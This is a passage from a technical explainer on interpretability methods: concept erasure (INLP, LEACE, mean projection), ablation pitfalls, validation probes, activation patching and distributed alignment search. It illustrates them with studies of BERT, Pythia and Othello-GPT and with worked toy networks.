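In their first experiment, Elazar and colleagues found almost no relation between how accurately a probe decoded a property and how much erasing that property hurt word prediction. The rank correlation was 8.5 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, with a p-value of 0.871. If probe accuracy were a guide to use, erasing the best-decoded properties should have done the most damage. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relation. The number of directions removed also differed greatly between properties, so Elazar and colleagues declined to rank them by importance. Phrase boundaries are still a clear counterexample to inferring use from decoding. A probe identified phrase starts with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, but erasing this information did not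 hurt word prediction.

The effects also varied greatly between kinds of word. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech in the hidden-word experiment, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners, such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". In 12,700 places that called for a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the edit and 3,982 times afterwards. This pattern makes the result more convincing, because removing the distinction between grammatical categories should cause this kind of mistake.

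Whether BERT uses a property also depends on the layer. Elazar and colleagues repeated the test at earlier layers, which left more of the network downstream of the erasure. When the word was visible, probes could decode coarse part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but erasing it did the most harm at layer 11 of 12. When the word was hidden, erasing phrase boundaries did more harm in the middle layers than at the end. BERT may have finished using them by the last step.

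### Why equal averages defeat a linear classifier

INLP's weakness is that it removes many directions. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that a single projection could remove gender from word embeddings as well as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. Their method, mean projection, removes the direction from the average of one class to the average of the other. When they added random projections afterwards, the overall effects on the embeddings matched INLP's. This suggests that INLP's later rounds do much the same as removing directions at random.

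*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved why the difference between averages is the right thing to remove. A linear classifier gives an activation h the score w·h + c, where w is the classifier's weights and c is a constant. Its average score is therefore w·μ₁ + c for plural nouns and w·μ₂ + c for singular nouns, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average activations for the two groups. If μ₁ and μ₂ are equal, the average scores are equal too, whatever the weights.

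Scores for individual nouns may still vary, but this variation cannot improve the classifier. Cross-entropy is convex, so by Jensen's inequality, replacing a set of scores with their average never increases the expected loss. A classifier that ignores the activation and gives every noun the same score therefore does at least as well as any other linear classifier. Conversely, if the averages differ, some linear classifier can beat a constant guess.

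The guarantee applies to the probe's loss, not its accuracy. Suppose nine plural nouns score 1, a tenth scores −9, and ten singular nouns all score 0. The plural and singular nouns both average 0, but a cut-off at 0.5 classifies 19 of the 20 correctly. Training a probe on cross-entropy would not produce this rule, because the one extreme noun would add too much to the loss.

### Making the smallest change

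Many edits make the class averages equal. Setting every activation to zero would do it. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit (with a constant shift allowed) that does so with the smallest mean squared change to the activations:

r(h) = h − S⁺PS(h − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the activations. The matrix S "whitens" the activations, making them vary equally in every direction. P picks out the part of the whitened activation that correlates with the labels, and S⁺ undoes the whitening. Subtracting the result from h removes only that part.

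A two-number example shows what the whitening achieves. Suppose the activation is (x, y), where x and y each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Only x differs on average between singular and plural nouns. Mean projection sets x to 0, which is a mean squared change of 1. LEACE replaces x with 0.8y, the best linear estimate of x from y. Since y has the same average for singulars and plurals, so does 0.8y, and LEACE removes the difference just as completely. But its mean squared change is only 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, because it keeps the part of x that can be linearly predicted from y.

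The difference is much larger in BERT. Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing with 18 part-of-speech tags. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by guessing, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Erasing part of speech with LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the greatest effect at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found layer 11 most important when BERT could see the word. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, where it is hard to tell whether the damage came from losing part of speech or from losing hundreds of other dimensions.

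(LEACE's guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the edit. As *Hidden not Deleted* notes, some dependence on the property may remain in new data, and nonlinear dependence may remain in any data.)

Because the edit is so small, Belrose and colleagues could apply it at every layer of larger language models, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted the edits in order, since each one changes the activations that later layers receive. Erasing part-of-speech information from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method, spectral attribute removal, raised the loss to 3.24. Both methods target the same property, so the size of the effect depends on the method as well as the network.

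Even LEACE may remove more than part of speech when researchers apply it at every layer. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, it raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20 bits. Predicting each token from its overall frequency alone would give a loss of 2.66 bits, and a model that had lost only its knowledge of part of speech should not do worse than that. Perhaps the later layers could not process the altered activations properly because they were unlike any they had processed in training.

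### Which conclusions survive a gentler edit?

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of Elazar and colleagues' six tests with all three methods. The table gives BERT's accuracy when it could see the word, with the random control in brackets. Without any edit, accuracy was 94.1%.

| Property erased | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
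|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, erasing dependency labels or fine part of speech now did less harm than removing random directions, so only coarse part of speech passed the control. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference from the original results to chance in how INLP trains its classifiers. In their run, INLP needed more rounds to remove fine part of speech. With mean projection or LEACE, all three properties pass easily, because removing 12 to 45 random directions hardly affects BERT. The hidden-word experiment gave the same pattern.

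The conclusion that BERT uses these three properties therefore still holds, and the evidence for it is now much stronger for dependency labels. However, the original effect sizes do not hold up. Erasing dependency labels caused a drop of 87 points in the original study but only 7 with LEACE, and fine part of speech has replaced dependency labels as the property with the largest effect. Mean projection gives a drop of about 15 points for dependency labels, twice as large as with LEACE, so even two careful methods give different estimates of how much BERT relies on a property.

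The finding about kinds of word also holds up. Erasing coarse part of speech with LEACE lowered performance by 68 points on determiners and not at all on nouns, although some categories in this analysis seem to contain very few words.

It is less clear whether the claim that probe accuracy does not track importance still holds. Among the three repeated properties, coarse part of speech is the easiest to decode and the least harmful to erase, which fits the claim. But Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not get the data for phrase boundaries, which had given the best evidence for it. They say that repeating the test on the three missing properties would probably show nothing new, because INLP had found no clear effects for them. That is fair for phrase boundaries but not for named entities, where Elazar and colleagues reported a loss of 11 points from erasing the property, compared with 1 point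 from erasing random directions.

### Following grammatical number through BERT

Testing a model on general word prediction reveals little about whether it uses a particular grammatical property, because most words can be guessed without it. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) chose a task that BERT cannot do without the property they were studying. They hid the verb in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" and checked whether BERT gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". To succeed, BERT has to use the number of the subject, "boy", rather than that of "keys". BERT does well on this task, so it must use grammatical number somewhere, and the researchers could look for where.

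They used INLP to erase number at one layer at a time, either from the subject noun's activation or from the activation at the hidden verb's position. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost. From layer 1 onwards, removing random directions never lowered accuracy by more than 1 point.

| Layer edited | Number erased at the noun | Number erased at the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
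| 1 to 5 | 27 to 32 | 0 to 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0 | 23 to 33 |

In the early layers, BERT relies on the grammatical number stored at the noun. By layer 9 it has copied this information to the verb, and from then on it relies on that copy. Yet a linear probe could read the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, so in the last four layers the number stored at the noun is decodable but BERT does not use it for this task.

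Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT stores number in different directions for nouns and verbs. Erasing the verb directions from the noun hardly changed BERT's accuracy, and neither did erasing the noun directions from the verb. A single probe trained on nouns and verbs together could read number from both, and from hidden verbs too, but erasing that probe's directions from the hidden verb reduced accuracy only slightly. The erasure experiments are therefore evidence against a single general representation of number in BERT, which a researcher might have inferred from the probe alone.

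Lasri and colleagues used ablation to find how information about the noun's number reaches the verb. In a model like BERT, a mechanism called attention lets the activation for one word take in information from other words. When they cut the attention link from the verb to the noun across a range of layers, accuracy fell by only about 10%. When they stopped all words from attending to the noun, it fell by up to 40%. Most of the information must therefore reach the verb through other words. Cutting a link blocks all the information that would pass along it, so the erasure results are needed to show that this includes number. Cutting the links in any single layer had almost no effect, since the information could get through in another layer.

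Solinsky and Pakhomov studied the same question in newer models with a different kind of edit. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned list, and looked for features that mark plurals. Removing these from a plural subject made the small language model Pythia-70M continue with "is" or "has" instead of "are" or "have". Editing the features that mark singulars had less effect, from which they infer that the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default. They report similar results for two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. They also found that only some of the features on plural nouns in Pythia-70M affected the verb when altered.

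## When does a removal test give the wrong answer?

A removal test can give a *false positive*, in which information looks used although the network ignores it, if the edit also alters other information. If the edit leaves some of the information in place, or another part of the network makes up for the loss, the result can be a *false negative*, in which information looks unused although the network relies on it. Stronger edits make false negatives less likely but false positives more likely.

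### Erasing a property that usually accompanies another

The toy network shows how a false positive arises. It answers "yes" with probability σ(4a), so it uses property A and ignores property B. Suppose each property holds for half the inputs, and the two agree on 90% of them. The correlation between a and b is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An experimenter who does not know how the network works tests whether it uses B by erasing B with INLP. This method repeatedly trains a linear classifier for a property and projects out the direction the classifier uses.

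Suppose the first classifier reads only b. Projecting out that direction turns (a, b) into (a, 0), and the network's answers do not change. An experimenter who stopped here would correctly conclude that the network does not use B. But INLP continues as long as a new classifier does better than guessing, and one can still predict B from a with 90% accuracy, so the second round also deletes a. The probability of "yes" becomes 0.5 for every input, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the network uses B.

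The two controls in amnesic probing would not reveal the mistake in a larger network. If a and b were two of the 768 numbers in an activation, removing two random directions would barely change a, so the random control would hardly reduce accuracy. In the other control, the experimenter supplies the correct label for B and retrains the final step. The retrained step could guess A from B and be right 90% of the time, so accuracy would recover from 50% to 90%. That would look like confirmation that the network had needed B.

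LEACE, which makes the smallest edit that defeats linear classifiers, does less damage. Here it subtracts from each number the part that b predicts linearly. Since the best linear estimate of a from b is 0.8b, the activation becomes (a − 0.8b, 0).

| A | B | Share of inputs | Activation after LEACE | Probability of the correct answer, before | Probability of the correct answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
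| present | present | 45% | (0.2, 0) | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| present | absent | 5% | (1.8, 0) | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| absent | present | 5% | (−1.8, 0) | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| absent | absent | 45% | (−0.2, 0) | 0.98 | 0.69 |

The first number always keeps its sign, so the network still gets every answer right, and an experimenter who measures accuracy will rightly conclude that it does not need B. But the network has become less confident in the 90% of cases where A and B match, and its average loss has risen from 0.03 to 0.48 bits, so someone who measures loss might conclude that it uses B. Belrose and colleagues measured the effect of concept scrubbing by the rise in loss, so their results could be misleading in the same way.

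Mean projection also preserves every answer in the toy network, although it lowers confidence in the matching cases to 0.62. So even after a careful edit, a small drop in performance may come from a correlated property. This could explain some of the accuracy BERT lost when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used LEACE to erase coarse part of speech.

No edit could do much better on these inputs, because anyone can predict B with 90% accuracy from an activation that carries full information about A. Fitting the edit on inputs where A and B agree only half the time solves this problem. INLP then stops after deleting b, and LEACE produces (a, 0). But the experimenter can choose such inputs only if they suspect that A matters and have labels for it.

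### Why a classifier mixes the two properties

The calculation above assumed that the first classifier reads only b, which favours INLP. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a classifier can also read other numbers, even under very favourable conditions. In the paper's setting, one group of numbers in the activation carries the property to be erased, and a separate group carries what the network needs for its main task. The first group is enough to predict the property perfectly, so a classifier gains no accuracy by reading the second. It will still read the second group if those numbers also predict the property among the inputs that are hardest to classify.

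This happens because of which boundary a classifier learns when several make no errors. A max-margin classifier learns the boundary farthest from the nearest input. Under mild conditions, a classifier trained with logistic loss approaches the same boundary if trained long enough.

Suppose an activation is (m, p). The network reads only m, and p carries the property to be erased. Inputs with the property give (1, 1) or (−1, 3), and inputs without it give (−1, −1) or (1, −3). A classifier that reads only p and one that reads m + p both make no errors. The nearest inputs are 1 away from the first classifier's boundary and 1.41 away from the second's, so training favors the second. INLP then projects out the direction (1, 1), which replaces m with (m − p)/2. The network ignored p before the edit, but after it, the number the network reads depends on p.

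Kumar and colleagues prove that further rounds of INLP cannot undo this mixing and that enough rounds can destroy all the information in the activation.

### Erasing a property from classifiers that ignore it

Kumar and colleagues then tested four kinds of text classifier, each with a different property to be erased. The first judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never", which are common in contradictions. The second judged a tweet's sentiment, and the property was the author's race. The third judged whether a tweet mentioned another user, and the property was the author's gender. The fourth had to detect number words such as "fifteen" in artificial text, and the property was the length of the text.

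They trained each classifier only on examples where the property had a single value, so the classifier did not use the property. They then applied INLP to its activations without retraining the classifier. A good erasure should therefore have had no effect. They repeated this with data in which the property and the correct answer agreed on anywhere from 50% of the examples, where the two are unrelated, to 100%.

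On the artificial text, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, no better than guessing, at every level of agreement. It fell faster when agreement was higher. At every level of agreement except 50%, the contradiction classifier's accuracy also eventually fell to chance, and both tweet classifiers' accuracy fell below 60%.

Stopping INLP as soon as accuracy began to fall did not solve the problem. With 80% agreement on the artificial text, accuracy first fell after about seven rounds. By then, INLP had made the classifier more dependent on text length, the property it was supposed to remove. Changing a text's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP.

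Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing would wrongly indicate that these classifiers use the property. They describe amnesic probing as inferring use from a drop in performance, which omits the method's controls. But their criticism still holds, because the toy network shows that the controls can miss this kind of error.

It is less certain that all the classifiers ignored the property. Like the networks that Ravichander and colleagues trained only on past-tense sentences, they may respond to it by accident. The artificial text is the most convincing case because Kumar and colleagues could change a text's length and observe the effect directly.

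They recommend a sanity check that also works for removal tests. Before erasing a property from the network of interest, a researcher can apply the same method to a network known not to use that property. If that network's performance falls too, a similar fall in the network of interest is not evidence that it uses the property.

They also propose a *spuriousness score* to measure how much a classifier relies on a property. It depends on accuracy in the minority of cases where the property and the correct answer do not go together, such as contradictions without negation words:

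score = |1 − (accuracy of the classifier / accuracy of a clean classifier)|

If a classifier is right in 60% of these cases and a clean one is right in 80%, the first has a score of 0.25. On the artificial text, the score correlated at 0.83 with the effect of actually changing the text's length.

A probe cannot replace such a check. Kumar and colleagues also studied adversarial training, in which a classifier learns its task while being penalised for activations from which a probe can predict the property. For the contradiction task, the probe's accuracy fell only to about the rate at which negation and contradiction agree, which is above 50%. A successful removal would give the same result, because a probe can predict negation that well from information about contradiction alone. But the score showed that the classifier still relied on negation.

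### Activations that no input produces

An edit can also cause a false positive by producing an activation unlike any the later layers received in training, as concept scrubbing may have done in Pythia. The later layers may then fail for reasons unrelated to the erased property.

Even when researchers ablate a single unit, the result may depend on what they replace its output with. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, mean ablation with its average over many inputs, and resampled ablation with its value on another randomly chosen input.

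Suppose a network has a unit v, which is 11 when B is present and 9 when B is absent. The later layers work properly if v is above 5 and perform at chance otherwise. Since v is always above 5 in normal operation, the network does not use the information about B. Setting v to 0 nevertheless makes the network perform at chance. Replacing v with its mean of 10 or resampling it has no effect.

Mean ablation can fail too. If v is +1 and −1 equally often, its mean is 0, a value that never occurs. If the later layers work correctly as long as the absolute value of v is above 0.5, zero and mean ablation both disrupt those layers, but resampling doesn't.

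Resampled ablation keeps each unit within its usual range, but it supplies false information where the others supply none. If we set a to zero in the toy network, every answer has a probability of 0.5, and the average loss is 1 bit. If we resample a, the network is confidently wrong half the time, and the average loss is 2.9 bits. Accuracy is 50% either way, so both methods show that the network uses a, but they give different estimates of how much the loss depends on it. Resampling can also create unusual combinations. In the correlated data, a and b differ on 10% of inputs, but if we resample b independently, they differ on 50%. This doesn't affect the toy network, but it might affect a network trained on few such combinations.

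A result is more convincing if several kinds of ablation agree. Researchers can also compare an edit with specificity controls, which are edits that should not have the same effect. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained a small network to predict the motion of two colliding objects. They edited its internal state once to change an object's velocity, then let it predict the next twelve steps by itself. They compared the results with those from no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target. The velocity edits passed these tests. Edits to an object's position failed the specificity controls, so even a large effect from a position edit would be poor evidence that the network uses position.

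### Information that survives the edit

Linear erasure can miss a property that the network uses, because later layers can perform nonlinear operations. Let property C again be that A and B are both present or both absent, and suppose that A and B now vary independently. If the downstream system answers "yes" with probability σ(4ab), it uses only C. But no linear classifier can predict C from (a, b) better than chance, so INLP stops without removing anything. LEACE makes no change either, because the average activation is already (0, 0) whether or not C holds. The network therefore performs as well as before, which makes C look unused.

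A researcher can check for this kind of false negative by training a nonlinear probe on the edited activations. It is less likely if the probe cannot predict the property, but if the probe still can, the network may still be using the information that remains.

However, the network may not use the information that survives. After LEACE erased B from the correlated toy network, the first number was 0.2, 1.8, −1.8 or −0.2. Each value occurs with only one combination of A and B, so a nonlinear probe could recover B perfectly, even though the network was not built to use B.

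The choice of layer also matters. The last step of a typical language model is close to a linear classifier, so information that determines the output should be linearly accessible by then. Earlier activations still pass through many nonlinear operations, which could use information that no linear probe can find.

### Backup components

A removal test can give a false negative even if the edit removes every trace of a property from one part of the network. Another part may hold a copy, or the information may take another route, as it did when Lasri and colleagues cut BERT's attention links in a single layer.

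In other cases, a component that normally contributes little becomes active when the main one is removed. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect.

A small change to the toy network reproduces the effect. Let a′ be a second copy of a, and let the network answer "yes" with probability

σ(4(a + (1 − |a|)a′))

In normal operation a is +1 or −1, so 1 − |a| is zero and the copy, a′, contributes nothing. If we delete a, then 1 − |a| becomes 1 and the copy replaces it. Deleting a′ alone has no effect either. An experimenter who removed one number at a time would conclude that the network needs neither, but removing both reduces its accuracy to chance.

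Flipping a from +1 to −1, by contrast, reverses the network's answer, because the backup copy stays inactive. The network therefore uses the information in a, under the definition of use as sensitivity to change, and the deletion test gave the wrong result. Deleting a also reveals this use if we hold the backup copy's contribution at its original value, here zero. The probability of "yes" then becomes 0.5.

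Holding the backup fixed measures what *a* contributes in normal operation, while removing both copies shows whether the network can do its task without the information. Concept scrubbing takes the second approach by erasing a property from every layer. This leaves fewer places for copies to survive, but a larger edit is also more likely to damage other properties or produce unfamiliar activations.

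### Measuring completeness and edit selectivity

To judge these risks, researchers need to measure how well an edit worked before they interpret its effect on the output. Canby, Davies and colleagues measure this with *validation probes* in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024). They train the validation probes and the probes that guide the edit on separate data, and choose the validation probes' data so that the target property does not correlate with the other property they measure.

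A validation probe gives each possible value of a property a probability. Canby and colleagues compare two sets of probabilities by their total variation distance, δ, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If a property has k possible values, removing it should leave the probe giving each a probability of 1/k. They define

completeness = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) × δ(after the edit, equal probabilities)

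For an edit that is meant to change a property to a new value, completeness is the probability that the probe gives to that value. They measure the effect on a property that should stay the same by

edit selectivity = 1 − δ(before the edit, after the edit)/m

where m is the largest distance possible from the probe's original prediction. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness C and edit selectivity S, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either one is low. Doing nothing is perfectly selective, for example, but should score close to zero.

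To apply these measures to the correlated toy network, suppose one validation probe assigns A a probability of σ(4a) and another assigns B a probability of σ(4b).

| Edit aimed at B | Completeness | Edit selectivity | Reliability | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 100% |
| Delete b only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| LEACE | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 100% |
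| INLP, two rounds | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 50% |

The scores correctly show that deleting b is the best edit and that INLP damaged A. This works because the validation probes stay fixed after the edit. A new probe trained after we deleted b could still predict B from a with 90% accuracy, which would make the best edit look incomplete. Canby and colleagues argue that fixed probes are appropriate because the network's later layers stay fixed too. We want to know whether the network already uses the information in its present form, and a probe that learns to recover it in a new form does not test that.

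### What Canby and colleagues found

Kumar and colleagues studied classifiers trained for particular tasks, whereas Canby and colleagues tested language models with no extra training for the task and compared more kinds of edit. The models had to choose the right verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the property to preserve was the number of the other noun, "keys". At the last layer, the validation probes identified the two properties with 97.3% and 94.4% accuracy, respectively.

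Two of the methods tested, INLP and RLACE, are linear and remove a property. RLACE looks for the smallest set of directions whose removal defeats a linear classifier. A third linear method, AlterRep, uses the directions found by INLP to push an activation towards the opposite value. The other three, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, are nonlinear and also aim for the opposite value. They use a nonlinear probe to find small changes to the activation that would make the probe predict that value. The table gives each method's best reliability at the last layer. Tests on the two largest models were limited because of the computation they required.

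| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| RLACE | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 | not tested | not tested |
| AlterRep | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| FGSM | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| PGD | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.94 | not tested | not tested |
| AutoAttack | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.94 | not tested | not tested |

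Each method has a setting that controls the strength of the edit, such as the number of directions removed. Raising it generally increased completeness and lowered edit selectivity, though the nonlinear methods lost little selectivity. INLP and RLACE tended to be much more selective than complete, so a removal test based on them might well miss a property that these models use.

The nonlinear methods were more reliable than the linear ones at every layer of every model, except in BERT's last three layers, where AlterRep did best. Canby and colleagues suggest that the models may store number nonlinearly, especially in their middle layers, but this does not fit the results at GPT-2's last layer, where linear methods should work well but INLP and AlterRep became much less reliable. The nonlinear methods' advantage does not seem to come from using nonlinear validation probes, since linear probes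 ranked the methods similarly.

More complete edits also had larger effects on the choice of verb, and methods that aim for the opposite value reduced accuracy to nearly zero. This fits the idea that incomplete edits lead us to underestimate how much a model uses the information. But the comparison with removal favours the opposite-value methods, because a model with no information about number would still guess many verbs correctly, while one with the opposite information would get nearly all of them wrong. At the last layer, the subject's number is also hard to separate from the verb form the model is about to produce, and Canby and colleagues say that editing earlier layers might have given different results.

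Their selectivity score also covers only one other property, whether the second noun is singular or plural. An edit could preserve that information and still damage the model's information about tense or the meaning of the subject. The damage would show up in a score only if someone had trained a validation probe for the damaged property.

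## What does replacing information show that removing it does not?

When researchers erase a property and the network's performance drops, they may not know whether the drop came from losing that property or from losing something else erased with it. Replacing the property's value with a different one is a stricter test. If the network uses the information, its output should change to a specific new answer that the researchers can predict.

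Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two, then adds the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, it answers 6, and given 4, 5 and 6, it answers 15. If the researcher is right, removing the intermediate sum from the first calculation should make the answer wrong, but the researcher can't predict what the wrong answer will be. Replacing that sum with the one from the second calculation, 4 + 5 = 9, should make the network answer 9 + 3 = 12. Neither input normally gives 12, and random damage is unlikely to produce it, so an answer of 12 is good evidence that the researcher is right.

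### Swapping part of an activation

In an *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, the new value comes from another input. It has four steps:

1. Run the network on one input, the source, and store its activation at the chosen layer.
2. Run the network on a second input, the base, as far as that layer.
3. Replace the part of the base's activation that supposedly carries the property with the same part of the source's activation.
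4. Let the downstream system finish the computation, and compare the output with the predicted one.

In the toy network that answers "yes" with probability σ(4a), let the base have property A but not B, and let the source have B but not A.

| Edit to the base | Activation (a, b) | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| None | (+1, −1) | 0.98 |
| Take a from the source | (−1, −1) | 0.02 |
| Take b from the source | (+1, +1) | 0.98 |
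| Remove a by setting it to zero | (0, −1) | 0.50 |

Removing *a* leaves the network's two answers about equally likely, while replacing it makes the network give a high probability to the answer that suits the source's value of A. With only two possible answers, one successful swap could be luck. An experimenter should therefore repeat the test on many pairs, including pairs where the base and source have the same value of A and the swap should change nothing.

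For subject-verb agreement, the base might be "The boy near the cars" and the source "The girls near the car". A language model should continue the first with "is" and the second with "are". If we replace the part of the activation for "boy" that carries grammatical number with the corresponding part for "girls", the model should continue the base with "are".

It is hard to replace only the information about grammatical number. If we swapped the whole activation for "boy" with the one for "girls", the model might well produce "are", but we would have changed the noun as well as its number. We could instead use "The boys near the cars" as the source, so that little except number differs. We could also swap only the directions that carry number, but we would have to find them first. The layer also matters. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT stops relying on the number stored at the noun by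 about layer 9, so a swap at the noun after that should have no effect.

### When does a network implement an algorithm?

Each of these predictions came from an idea about the steps the network follows. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) express such ideas as algorithms with named intermediate variables. An algorithm for agreement might first set a variable X to "singular" or "plural", then choose the verb. An *alignment* pairs each variable with a part of the network's activation.

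The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network, under a given alignment, if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. For swaps, this means that

N(b, X ← s) = A(b, X ← s)

for every base b and source s. The left side is the network's answer to b when the part aligned with X comes from s. The right side is the algorithm's answer to b when the value of X comes from s. Real networks rarely meet this standard perfectly, so researchers report *interchange accuracy*, the percentage of swaps for which the two answers agree.

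Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that takes two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. The obvious algorithm stores p in one variable and q in another and then combines them. The network stores them in a rotated form:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. It gets all four inputs right. Now let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), and suppose we align p with h₁. After a swap of p, the algorithm has p = 1 and q = 1 and answers "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. The total is only 1.54, so the network answers "false".

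The network and the algorithm agree on the other 15 pairs of base and source, so the interchange accuracy is 94%. But even a broken network that always answered "false" would score 75%, because the algorithm answers "false" after 12 of the 16 swaps. Interchange accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline of this kind.

The mismatch does not show that the network fails to implement the algorithm. If we rotate the activation back by 20 degrees, the first number becomes p and the second becomes q. When we swap the first rotated number and then undo the rotation, all 16 pairs agree.

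### Learning which directions to swap

Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance, so Geiger and colleagues' *distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns it from the effects of swaps. The researcher chooses a layer, an algorithm and the number of dimensions to assign to each variable. For many pairs of inputs, the algorithm gives the answer that the network should produce after a swap. DAS rotates the base and source activations, swaps the chosen dimensions, rotates the result back and runs the downstream system. It then adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to make those answers more probable, while the network's weights stay fixed.

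If the variable takes up a single direction v, of length 1, the swap is

h′ = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v

where h_b and h_s are the base and source activations. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was in the base. A later version, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) calls Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

Training a linear probe optimises a direction to predict a label, whereas DAS optimises a direction to change the network's output in the right way. A direction that correlates with the property therefore scores no better under DAS if the downstream system ignores it.

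Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on small networks that had learned to compare two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They compared three algorithms that solve the task. The first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the results. The second works out only whether the left pair matches before the final step. The third stores the first object and computes everything else in the final step. The table gives interchange accuracy for a network with 16 units per layer, along with the best result of a search that swapped groups of ordinary units.

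| Intermediate variables | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Groups of units, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 57% | 50% | 60% |
| Whether the left pair matches | 90% | 56% | 50% | 64% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 53% | 51% | 50% |

A removal test could not have distinguished these algorithms so sharply, because the network's answer after a swap depends on which algorithm it uses. The results in the first layer favour the algorithm that checks both pairs. Geiger and colleagues also searched within the directions for "the left pair matches" to find a smaller set that carried the first object's identity, but none did better than chance. One weakness is that they report the best of three runs, measured on the same examples that DAS used to learn the rotation.

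A perfect score can hide finer structure. In another experiment, BERT's task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and "A man is talking to someone in a car". DAS found directions in layer 9 that gave 100% interchange accuracy for the relation between the two words, here that a taxi is a kind of car. But Geiger and colleagues could split these directions into separate parts for the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of 97% or 98%. The directions therefore represented the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation.

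### Editing the board in a network that plays Othello

The best-known replacement experiment uses Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues (2022) trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the rules or the board. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use the experiment to ask whether a model's internal states affect its behaviour. There are far too many possible games to memorise, yet Othello-GPT learned to give legal moves a high probability. Li and colleagues then trained probes to identify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank from the model's activations. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

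Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the usual doubts about probes apply here. The probes might have learned the rules and computed the board from the list of moves, or the model might not use the information they extract. To test this, an experimenter can edit the activation to encode a different board and check whether the model then predicts moves that are legal on that board.

We can use the rules of Othello to predict precisely how an edit should change the model's output. A player may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. Suppose it is Black's turn, and three neighbouring squares in a row contain, in order, a black disc, a white disc and nothing. Black may play on the empty square. If we edit the activation so that the middle disc counts as black, that move no longer traps a disc in this row. Its probability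 should fall unless another line makes it legal, and the probability of any newly legal move should rise. In Goldstein and Levinstein's deliberately simplified picture, one number in the activation is 1 for a black square, 0 for a blank one and −1 for a white one, and the edit changes this number from −1 to 1.

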